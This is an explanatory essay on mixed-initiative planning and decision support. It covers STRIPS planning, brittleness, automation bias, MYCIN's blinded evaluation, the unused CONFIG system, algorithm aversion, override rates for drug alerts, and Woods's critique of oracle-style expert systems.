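# Precedents in mixed-initiative planning and human-in-the-loop decision support

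## Machines that propose plans, people who decide

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program both contribute to one plan, and either can take the next step. It is a branch of human-in-the-loop decision support, in which software informs, proposes or reviews and a person decides. Since the 1970s, engineers have built such systems for physicians, repair technicians, airline crews, military staffs, delivery dispatchers and Mars rover teams.

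Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, made the usual case for sharing planning between people and machines. They argued that planning by hand takes large teams of trained experts, is expensive and error-prone, and scales badly, while automatic planners fit poorly into human organisations for both psychological and technical reasons. They also conceded that few successful mixed-initiative systems had been deployed by then.

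### Plans, planners and advisers

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues adopted the textbook definition of a plan as "a representation of a course of action". Planning is deciding on that course before acting.

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a hand-written model of what each action requires and changes. The pattern comes from STRIPS, a program for a Stanford Research Institute robot that pushed boxes from room to room. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) gave the program a list of facts describing the starting state, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can be taken), a list of facts it deletes, and a list of facts it adds. Facts on neither list stay the same, so the programmer doesn't have to write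 down everything that each action leaves unchanged.

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists to give advice or a diagnosis. A mechanic might supply the rule that if an engine turns over but will not start, and there is fuel in the tank, the fuel pump may be faulty. The program chains many such rules together and does not have to search for a sequence of actions.

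A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. The term describes the software's role, so it can also apply to a classical planner or an expert system when the output goes to someone who is free to reject it.

### A truck with two loads

Suppose a truck stands at a depot beside a load of flour and a load of timber. The flour must go to a bakery and the timber to a workshop. One road joins the depot to the bakery, and another joins the bakery to the workshop. A STRIPS description of the job needs three kinds of action.

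| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load an item at X | truck at X; item at X | item at X | item in truck |
| Drive from X to Y | truck at X; a road joins X and Y | truck at X | truck at Y |
| Unload an item at X | truck at X; item in truck | item in truck | item at X |

The crudest search tries every possible action from each state, starting with the first, until it reaches a state where the flour is at the bakery and the timber is at the workshop. The three possible first actions are to load the flour, load the timber, or drive to the bakery empty. The truck can be in three places and each load in four (the same three, or aboard the truck), which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. A computer can search those instantly. With ten loads and twenty places, there are 20 × 21<sup>10</sup> states, more than 300 trillion.

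Fikes and Nilsson expected this kind of growth and designed STRIPS to start from what was missing. The program tries to prove the goal from the current facts. When the proof fails, it looks for an action that would add a missing fact. Here "flour at bakery" is missing, and unloading the flour there would add it. That action requires the flour to be aboard and the truck to be at the bakery, so these become subgoals. Loading the flour at the depot, which is already possible, achieves the first, and driving to the bakery achieves the second. The program simulates the three actions and returns to the original goal, where the timber is still missing.

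The truck is now in the wrong place, so it has to go back to the depot, load the timber, and drive through the bakery to the workshop. That plan works and takes eight steps. A search that also compares other orderings finds a six-step plan: load the flour, load the timber, drive to the bakery, unload the flour, drive to the workshop, unload the timber. No plan can be shorter, because the flour and the timber must each be loaded and unloaded, and the truck must make at least two drives.

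If a flood closes the road between the bakery and the workshop, the model still treats the road as a fixed fact, because no action deletes it and the programmer wrote nothing about floods. The six-step plan remains correct within the model, where every precondition holds when the plan needs it, but the actual truck stops at the bakery with the timber still aboard. This sharp failure in situations that a program's designers did not model is called brittleness.

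If someone removes the flooded road from the model, the program searches every state it can still reach and reports that no plan exists. This is again correct relative to the model, but the driver knows a farm lane from the depot to the workshop that nobody entered into it. She delivers the flour, drives back to the depot and takes the lane.

The robot at Stanford had the same problem. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the state after executing a plan often differed from the one the planner had expected. STRIPS assumed that only one action happened at a time and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. They therefore added an execution monitor, a routine that works out which facts the remaining steps depend on at each point in a plan. Once the truck has dropped the flour, the remaining steps depend on the flour staying where it is, the truck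 being at the bakery, the timber being aboard, and the road onward being open.

After each step, the monitor tests these sets of facts, starting with the goal and working back. It can then skip a step that has become unnecessary by chance, repeat one that failed, or call for a new plan if none of the sets holds. It assumes that the robot's sensor reports are correct. For the truck, such a monitor is useful only if somebody reports the flood, and it has no way to discover the lane.

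In the volume that Ferguson and colleagues edited, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens doubt that a more diligent programmer could have put everything into the model. They suggest that every domain may have what they call unmodellable aspects. Modellers may forget a specialised feature until a "solution" violates it, the formal language may be unable to express the feature, or its variations may be too many and too particular to be worth writing down. Even the constraints that are included, meaning conditions a plan must satisfy, such as a time window or a power limit, can mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that some constraints in aviation are relaxed in practice. For example, controllers may let an aircraft fly west at an altitude reserved for eastbound traffic if no eastbound traffic is there.

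Goals are also hard to write down. *Planning as an Iterative Process*, a NASA paper by a different Smith (2012), argues that scientists planning a rover's day begin without a clear idea of what is achievable or how much they value each goal, and find out by looking at candidate plans. If that is right, a program that needs a complete statement of the goal before it can plan may need something its users cannot yet supply.

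### Four jobs and the ways to divide them

To get from a goal to a finished delivery, a person or a machine has to propose a plan, check it for faults, choose whether to go ahead with it (or with which of several), and execute it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide automated work in general along similar lines. They list acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action, and they treat the degree of automation as a separate design choice for each. Their scheme has no separate category for checking an existing plan. In planning, checking should be treated separately, because a program or a person can be good at checking a plan and poor at inventing one.

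Four divisions of the work recur in the systems that engineers have built.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who checks | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine proposes, person approves | program | mostly the person | person |
| Person proposes, machine reviews | person | program, against its model | person |
| Both edit one plan | both | both | person |
| Person steers the machine's search | program, within limits the person sets | program for written constraints, person for the rest | person |

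The machine gives the truck driver a finished plan of six steps, and the driver approves or rejects it. This approval step keeps a person responsible for the decision. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* rejects fully automated planning in many situations where it describes human responsibility as paramount. But the driver has to find any flaw in the plan without having gone through the reasoning that produced it.

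In the reverse arrangement, the driver writes the plan and the program checks it for unmet preconditions. It would flag a step that unloads timber she had never loaded, but it would also wrongly flag the farm lane. In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) built a tool of this sort for a fire chief, who assembles a response to a fire step by step while a planner validates the sequence and offers suggestions. A typical action, calling an ambulance to a site, requires an available ambulance and a connecting road. They stress that the planner and the human can have different models of the same situation. A sound suggestion may therefore look poor to the person, and the person may know something missing from the planner's model.

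*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a system in which a manager and a program edit one plan, routing trains across a map of the eastern United States. The manager can talk, type or point. In one session the manager asked to send trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would cause a five-hour delay, which the manager accepted. For a train from Atlanta to Syracuse, the program prompted the manager for a route, drew one through Cincinnati and reported construction on the way. The manager sent the train via Charleston and Buffalo instead. The exchange follows a cycle: pick a goal to work on, gather constraints, produce a concrete solution as early as possible, then let the person criticise, correct or accept it.

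The system's builders had deliberately weakened its route planner to force this sort of conversation, so the session shows how shared editing works but not that it beats a strong planner working alone. They had a better argument for shared editing from an hour of recorded problem-solving between two humans. Only 23 percent of the utterances suggested courses of action, so a planner that only produces plans would take over less than a quarter of that conversation. Another 25 percent evaluated or compared options, and much of the rest established facts or cleared up misunderstandings.

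A person can also steer the program, influencing how it searches for a plan but leaving the choice of steps to it. Smith lists the usual controls: which goal to work on next, which action to use for it, and where in the plan an action should go. The driver could tell the program to avoid the flooded road and search again. But such a constraint can only remove possibilities. To make the lane available, somebody has to change the model itself, which many systems do not let the user do.

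The boundaries between these arrangements are unclear, and the meaning of "mixed-initiative" varies. Smith uses the term whenever humans actively take part in planning. James Allen's definition, quoted by Jiang and Arkin (2015), is narrower: each party contributes what it does best, and in the most general cases the two negotiate their roles as the work goes on. In PASSAT, which Myers, Jarvis and colleagues call mixed-initiative, the user writes the plan with help from a library of templates. Grover and colleagues place the TRAINS work among systems where the planner leads and humans advise it, which is hard to reconcile with the TRAINS-95 builders' own description of two participants on roughly equal ground. Asking who does each of the four jobs in a system is safer than relying on the label.

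Either a machine or a person can execute the plan under any of these arrangements. A rover carries out the plan it receives, but astronauts, as Smith notes, may reorder steps or substitute equipment, and any later replanning has to allow for that.

An experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) suggests that the division of work between person and computer affects results. Thirty people ran a simulated control task under various divisions, with several automation failures. Automating the execution of decisions helped performance most in normal running but hurt recovery when the automation failed. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This counts against the assumption that two contributors must do better than one, though the task was one of continuous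 control and the result may not carry over to plans that people draw up in advance.

### What the person does with the proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. Anchoring is the influence of a first proposal on later judgment. A driver without automation bias can still be anchored. She rejects the flooded leg, but looks for a detour from the bakery to the workshop because the plan had put her at the bakery, and never thinks of the lane that starts at the depot. A person overrides the machine by rejecting or changing its proposal. The tool's design affects automation bias, anchoring and overrides. In the study by Smith and colleagues, one design led four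 times as many airline pilots to accept a poor change to a flight plan.

People's use of a system, their trust in it, and the quality of the resulting plans are three separate measurements. Observers can measure use by counting how often people consult the program and how often they adopt its output. Trust is a belief about the program, which researchers usually measure through questionnaires or interviews. Plan quality has to be scored against the world, because a flooded route would still score perfectly against the program's own model if the flood were missing from it. Quality may also have several parts. An airline flight plan, for example, has to balance safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against one another.

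Use, trust and good results can easily occur separately. A driver may run the route-planning program every morning because her employer requires it, and believe none of it. Another may trust it completely and follow its route into the water. A third may never open it and still deliver on time by taking the lane.

In experiments, results similarly differ between measures. In the 1999 control-task study, letting the computer select among options lowered workload and raised people's awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Grover and colleagues tested planning support in a related tool that helps graduate students draw up a programme of study, and found that validation and suggestions cut planning time and raised satisfaction. Neither result measures the quality of the programmes. The TRAINS-95 builders reported that more than 100 people had used their system, a figure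 that measures only use.

Override rates are particularly easy to misread. A low rate may mean that the proposals were good or that people had stopped checking them, while a high rate may reflect stubborn users or a model with missing roads. Someone has to score both the machine's plan and the person's replacement to tell these explanations apart.

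## MYCIN and CONFIG: expert systems that went unused

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to advise physicians in hospitals and private practices on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. In a blinded test, outside specialists approved its prescriptions more often than those of any physician in the comparison, but it never entered routine patient care.

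### How MYCIN reached a prescription

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of rules with the form "if A and B, then there is evidence for C". Under one typical rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. This strength, called a certainty factor, ranges from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive strengths *a* and *b*, the program combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). A second rule of strength 0.5 would raise the 0.6 to 0.8.

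MYCIN reasoned backwards from possible conclusions. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter in the team's retrospective book, it held a list of 120 organisms. To test an organism, it found the rules that would support that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions through further rules or by asking the physician. It then chose drugs to cover the likely organisms (rarely more than half a dozen), allowing for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug. Later critics called this kind of program an oracle-style aid, because it takes in data and gives an answer for the person to accept or reject.

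Backward reasoning let MYCIN ask specific questions that a physician could answer in a word or two. The team chose it largely so that the program would not have to understand free English, as they explain in another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. But MYCIN controlled the conversation, so a physician who already knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait for the program to ask for it.

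### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. An earlier evaluation on blood infections had encouraging results, but it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case.

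For the new study, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The team ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case without changing the program. Five Stanford infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any textbook they wanted. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription for each case.

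Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They received them in random order and a standard format, without knowing who the prescribers were or that one was a computer program. For each case, each specialist wrote his own recommendation, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The table counts the first two categories as acceptable.

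| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

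MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, but that group included the student, so the result does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It does support Yu and colleagues' claim that the program compared favourably with the specialists. The researchers named the small number of cases as the main limitation.

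The evaluators also often disagreed with each other, and even the top scorer won approval only about two-thirds of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four evaluators wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so MYCIN did not get a majority.

The hospital's own physicians matched MYCIN on two of the three measures, but only by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs guard against a missed organism but expose the patient to toxic effects and new infections. MYCIN covered every treatable organism while prescribing more selectively.

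The team fed MYCIN prepared summaries, so the study measured the quality of its advice but not the work of getting that advice from a terminal while treating a patient. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not answered whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost or what its legal implications were.

### The ward trial that never happened

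The team had already stopped working on MYCIN by the time the evaluation appeared in 1979. They had originally intended to test it on hospital wards, but they abandoned the trial because they predicted that physicians would reject the system. Physicians therefore never rejected it in practice. From late 1978, the team kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects.

They based their prediction mainly on the extra work a consultation would require. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of which asked for laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine that paused between questions when it was busy, so a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The team considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and they doubted that a research machine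 could give physicians reliable service.

The team also doubted that physicians wanted help. It had evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose them. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes this as a demonstrated need for the program without a *recognized* need among the people who would have to use it.

Other reasons had little to do with users. Two of the project's physicians, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. Funding was hard to find for extending a program that was already large and competent, and the researchers preferred to work on its computer science weaknesses in a new system. They maintain that they could have overcome all of this and that the expected rejection was the deciding factor. That is plausible, but they also admit that they had lost enthusiasm for a trial.

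MYCIN went out of date soon after the team stopped maintaining it. Within five years a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover them. A hospital using the program would have needed specialists to keep revising it.

The team had long believed that physicians would accept a program's advice if it could explain its reasoning, so they gave MYCIN commands for asking why it needed a fact and how it had reached a conclusion. They had no proof that this would help, because getting it would have required a controlled study in a clinic. Instead, they surveyed physicians who had attended a tutorial on artificial intelligence and a comparison group from the surrounding community. Respondents in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) judged the ability to explain its reasoning the most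 important requirement for an advice-giving program. But the survey only recorded what physicians said they wanted. MYCIN already offered explanations, and its builders still expected it to fail because it was slow and awkward to access.

MYCIN's developers designed its successor, ONCOCIN, to fit the working day of a cancer clinic. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment programmes, and much of its knowledge came from the programmes' written protocols. Before building it, the team studied how information moved through the clinic and showed staff mock-ups until everyone was satisfied.

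Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981. Physicians there already filled in a paper form for each patient, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a form on a screen. They could enter most facts in any order or leave them out. While they typed, a separate program worked out a treatment recommendation, which they could accept or modify. A session took five to seven minutes and produced the notes and test orders that someone would otherwise have had to prepare. Because the team changed the medical task, the interface and the computing arrangements together, it is unclear which change mattered most, though all of them made the program easier for physicians to consult.

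### Ten years of improving CONFIG

In the early 1980s a large computer company began developing CONFIG, an expert system for its sales representatives. It was meant to catch errors in a computer's configuration (the set of components a customer was ordering) before the representative quoted a price. McGraw Hill's *CompuSys*, a teaching case that gives the company a pseudonym, follows the project from its first prototype to its cancellation in 1992.

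A small group of representatives tried the prototype between November 1981 and January 1982. They complained that it was slow, hard to use and separate from the system in which they normally prepared quotations. The project's leaders promised to fix these faults and have CONFIG running in sales offices during 1983, but it was not running there by the end of that year. In 1985 the engineers linked it to the quotation system. Representatives who used the linked version found that their quotes took longer than those of colleagues who did not use CONFIG.

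Meanwhile, the project's projected financial returns remained high. In 1982 the team estimated its net present value (the value today of the expected gains minus the costs) at $43.9 million over five years. A second analysis in 1985 gave $55.7 million for a new five-year period, and a third in 1987 gave at least $41.1 million. But the program could save money by preventing errors in quotations only if representatives used it to prepare them. By 1990 it still was not widely used, and one executive observed that hardly anyone would miss it if the company switched it off.

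Markus and Keil analysed the case in *If We Build It, They Will Come* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1994). They argued that many unused systems suffer from bad business design: the builders improve one part of a process but make the whole work worse. Companies usually blame poor usability or managers who failed to promote the system. At this company, the representatives' incentives and workflow discouraged them from using CONFIG. Their job was to make sales, and CONFIG slowed down the quotations that customers were waiting for. Fewer errors would benefit the company, but the representatives had to spend the extra time.

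The teaching case records complaints about CONFIG's speed, ease of use and connection to the quotation system, but none about wrong configurations. More accurate rules would therefore have done little to help the people who avoided it.

The company kept funding the project for so long partly because bad news had no effect. According to executives whom McGraw Hill quotes, the project's leaders dismissed negative reports from the field as hearsay, asked for repeat surveys and then interpreted the answers favourably. The project did not enter the official budget review until 1992. By then one of the leaders had died and the other had left, and a new vice president stopped the project.

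Configuration programs could succeed in other parts of a business. XCON, originally called R1, began with a meeting in December 1978 between Carnegie Mellon University researchers and managers at Digital Equipment Corporation, which had been struggling to automate the configuration of its computers. *R1* (1982), by the program's designer John McDermott, describes how it took a customer's order, worked out what had to be changed or added for the computer to function, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing organisation used the program regularly.

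In manufacturing, the customer had already placed the order, and someone had to work out the configuration before assembly could begin. XCON did this work for the staff, who also had to deal with any faulty orders. CONFIG added a task for people whose main concern was the sale. The comparison is rough, because preparing a quote differs from preparing an order for assembly, but it makes CONFIG's failure harder to blame on rule-based technology.

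### What became of the first commercial systems

People wrote about MYCIN and CONFIG because they were striking cases. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, looked at a broader group. He took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987 and found out by telephone what had become of many of them. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

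Gill attributed long-term disuse mainly to four managerial problems: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why many of these systems were short-lived. MYCIN had at least two of the four problems, since its medical experts left and its rules went out of date. For a decade, CONFIG's users did not accept it, but the company kept funding it.

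Only one of the four problems concerns the user's attitude to the program. People may stop using a system they all like because the only person who understood its rules took another job.

### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

MYCIN's builders and CONFIG's critics explained non-use mainly by time, effort and reward. Psychologists have asked the narrower question of whether people still prefer human judgment when consulting a program takes almost no time or effort.

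*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, often themselves, for predictions that would earn them money. One task was to predict how well students would do in a business school, based on their applications. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same or larger mistakes.

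The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could choose to use a model's forecasts or their own. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly. The effect persisted even when the limit on adjustments was very tight. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better predictions, because their answers stayed close to the model's. ONCOCIN had allowed physicians to modify its treatment recommendations decades earlier, although nobody tested whether that was why they used it. Another approach was to have the physician propose a plan and the program criticise it.

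Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made a numerical estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph or the future rank of a popular song, then received advice and could revise the estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. Participants revised their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

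These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, people became averse to the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants typically received advice without a record of its performance. The appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was weaker still among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

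The intended users of MYCIN and CONFIG were more like those professionals than the lay participants. They could rely on their own judgment, and in daily use they would have seen the program's mistakes, both of which make rejection more likely. However, a forecasting experiment puts the advice on the screen and asks for a response a few seconds later, so it cannot measure how many people would have walked down a corridor to get the advice.

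### When an override is correct

Hospital prescribing software checks each order as the physician enters it, so the physician doesn't have to walk down the corridor to consult a separate system. It interrupts with a drug-safety alert if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy or the new drug interacts with another. The physician can change the order or override the alert and continue.

Physicians override many medication alerts. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found override rates between 49 and 96 percent in the published studies. Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), examined about 157,000 alerts from 2009 to 2011 and found that physicians had overridden 52.6 percent.

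Nanji and colleagues then reviewed a sample of the overrides and found that, on average, about half were appropriate, though the share varied widely by type of alert. Overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate 92 percent of the time, compared with only 12 percent for overrides of warnings that a patient's kidney function called for a different drug or dose. Physicians had overridden these two kinds of alert at nearly the same rate, 77 and 78 percent, so the override rate could not be used to judge whether the overrides were mostly appropriate.

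A drug interaction alert can be accurate without justifying a change to the prescription. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, or the physician may already have ordered blood tests to watch for the effect. Software without access to those facts will issue the warning anyway. One physician may override it because she knows them, while another may override it out of habit because the last twenty warnings were irrelevant. If the patient is unharmed, a reviewer who looks only at the outcome will count both decisions as correct.

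A fair comparison of the physician's order with the program's proposed change must therefore be based on what the physician knew at the time. It must also include the alerts that physicians followed.

Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts, 50 of which concern a real danger. A physician who overrides them all without reading them will be right 95 percent of the time but will miss every real danger. A colleague who reads them, heeds the 50 and overrides the other 950 will have an override rate of 95 percent, close to the first physician's 100 percent. Override rates are similarly hard to interpret for warehouse workers who depart from a program's instructions.

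## The repair-technician study of an expert system

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports a study of technicians who used an expert system to diagnose equipment faults. The program was an oracle-style aid that asked the technicians for observations and then announced a conclusion. The study provides evidence of how people work through real cases with such a program, which is largely missing from MYCIN's history because MYCIN was never used on the wards.

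Two years earlier, one of the three researchers, Woods (1985), had argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that this arrangement was a poor design even when the program's diagnoses were good. He examined a "hypothetical computer consultant" and left readers to judge how closely it resembled real expert systems. He cited the MYCIN evaluation as an example of judging a program by whether its answers are usually correct. He argued that designers should instead judge the person and the program together, and that the pair should do better than either could alone.

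### A consultation, step by step

In the typical session Woods describes, the user starts the program, which then controls data gathering and offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. A hypothetical repair shows where this can go wrong.

Suppose the delivery truck has driven through the flood and will not start the next morning. A mechanic opens a diagnostic program that contains the fuel-pump rule from the earlier example. The first question is whether the engine turns over. She turns the key, hears that it does, and enters "yes". The next question is whether there is fuel in the tank. The gauge reads half full, so she enters "yes" again. The program diagnoses a faulty fuel pump and recommends a new one.

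The mechanic knows about the flood and suspects that water has got into the fuel, but the program has no question about floods, so she can't enter this. When she asks for an explanation, the program shows the rule it applied, whose two conditions are both true. The explanation is accurate but doesn't help her, because the problem is a missing rule. She can fit the pump as advised, or reject the advice and start again without the program.

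Two mechanics could give the same program the same answers and then act differently. One who had only answered the questions would probably fit the pump and find that the truck still wouldn't start. The other, having thought about the fault all along, might first drain some fuel into a jar and see water settle at the bottom.

### The person as data gatherer and filter

A diagnostic program needs someone to supply facts about the equipment and act on its conclusions. Designers usually leave both jobs to the user, who becomes, as Woods puts it, an interface between the machine and its environment. The user spends the session answering questions the program chooses, then has to catch any wrong conclusion after taking little part in the reasoning behind it.

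The mechanic is responsible for the repair and has the authority to override the program. But if accepting and rejecting are her only practical options, she may not be able to use that authority well. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. Some users escape it by always rejecting the machine's output, perhaps after finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others stop overriding it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. For example, most mechanics would install the recommended part if their garage demanded a written justification for ignoring the program but asked nothing when the part failed to fix the truck.

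People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. An expert system acting as an oracle takes over the reasoning but leaves the technician responsible, which also affects who is blamed afterwards. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that an investigation should start with the erroneous action, because the error is a symptom rather than a cause. An investigator who stops at "the mechanic approved the wrong part" will never ask why the program had no question about floods.

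Designers who noticed that users rejected good advice often treated this as a problem with the users. Woods quotes one proposal to let physicians report the facts they thought important even if the program didn't use them. In the garage, this would be a box where the mechanic could type "flood" without changing the diagnosis. Woods also criticised attempts to win acceptance by packaging the advice with useful record-keeping, which is close to what ONCOCIN did. This criticism seems a little unfair to ONCOCIN, whose form saved physicians work. But a convenient form doesn't help a physician recognise bad advice.

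Confidence scores can make the filtering harder. Many expert systems ranked possible diagnoses by a likelihood score calculated by non-standard methods. Woods pointed out that such scores usually support only a ranking, although the screen presents them as if the sizes of the gaps between them were meaningful. If the program gives the fuel pump 0.8 and the ignition 0.4, the mechanic may wrongly conclude that the pump is twice as likely to be at fault. The scores also don't determine what to do first, since checking the ignition might be worth doing first if it takes two minutes and replacing the pump takes all day.

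The technician could check the program's diagnosis by making her own and comparing the two, but if they disagreed, she would still have to choose whether to accept or reject the program's. Woods compared making a second diagnosis to installing a second copy of the same component for reliability. Engineers can also use two different components that fail in different ways, and he thought designers should consider which arrangement would make the person and program more reliable together.

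Woods quotes an account from integrated-circuit design that describes the same trouble in a program that produces plans. The program laid out a circuit by itself and sometimes left five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer did not know why the program had placed the components where it did, and so had to rethink the whole layout.

Better explanations might have helped, but some companies had reasons to withhold them. Woods had heard developers worry that competitors could reconstruct a product from the chains of rules it displayed. Others feared that good explanations would make technicians skilled enough to leave and compete with the company.

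### Losing the skill to catch errors

The person who filters a machine's answers needs enough expertise to recognise a wrong one. Bainbridge (1983) had already raised a related problem in factories and process plants, arguing in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Under what she called the classic approach, the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions and has to take over when the automatic equipment cannot cope, after long periods with little chance to practise.

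Woods extended the worry about manual skill to diagnosis, since people learn both through practice. A mechanic who has spent five years answering a program's questions may know less about fuel systems than one who has spent five years finding faults. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) describe the same danger in automated systems. They write that operators who monitor passively are less able to improve how the system runs and cannot switch from routine scanning to detecting, diagnosing and correcting a failure. They link passive monitoring to training that teaches fixed responses to particular signals.

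How quickly diagnostic skill fades probably depends on how much practice people get elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that the handover itself is also difficult. *Cognitive Engineering Models* (Mitchell, 1993) cites research on control systems in which people could not move effectively from monitoring to active control once automation passed an optimum level. The 1999 control-task experiment also suggests that the handover is difficult. These findings may apply less to a mechanic with a broken truck, who usually has time to think, unlike someone controlling a system from moment to moment.

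Nearly thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted.

### The "Greek Oracle" and the good adviser

Developers of medical software came to share some of these objections. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) looked back on the 1970s enthusiasm for expert consultant programs. They blamed the programs' limited spread partly on the ambitious model of diagnostic support that early developers had adopted. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Miller and Masarie redesigned how physicians worked with Internist-1, an early diagnostic program, when they developed its successor, QMR, which was much more interactive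 and put the user in control.

Limited use is weak evidence against oracles, however, because a more interactive program can also be too slow to consult. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) warned that it was misleading to judge the field by the absence of any single widely used program. He wrote that diagnostic systems were by then ubiquitous, though many were simple.

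Woods's alternative was a consultant that works more like a member of staff, supplying information while the user stays in charge of solving the problem, rather than one that replaces the user's reasoning by taking the problem away and returning a solution. For the mechanic, such a tool might list other reasons an engine might not start, show which of her tests would distinguish between them, or warn that a new pump will also fail if there is water in the tank.

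He drew partly on research by Alty and Coombs, who had studied a university's advisory service for computer users. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and offered a solution with little explanation. This usually solved the immediate problem, but often not the difficulty that had brought the person in. In the better meetings, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

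The parallel with expert systems is striking, but the successful meetings Woods describes involved experienced computer users. People who already know a good deal may be easier to help, whoever controls the conversation. A novice who cannot yet frame a useful question might do better with an adviser who asks the questions.

### When following the oracle is the better policy

A study of technicians using one expert system cannot establish how people fare with oracle-style aids in general. Mitchell reports further evidence from a series of experiments at Georgia Tech, in which advice-giving systems repeatedly failed to improve overall performance. This was mainly because people did not ask for the advice or did not take it, even though asking carried no penalty in two of the studies. In another study, an aid recommended the next procedure automatically, and users disliked it so much in a pilot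 that the researchers had to tone it down. These results support the half of the double bind in which people reject the machine, but provide much less evidence about people who accept its mistakes.

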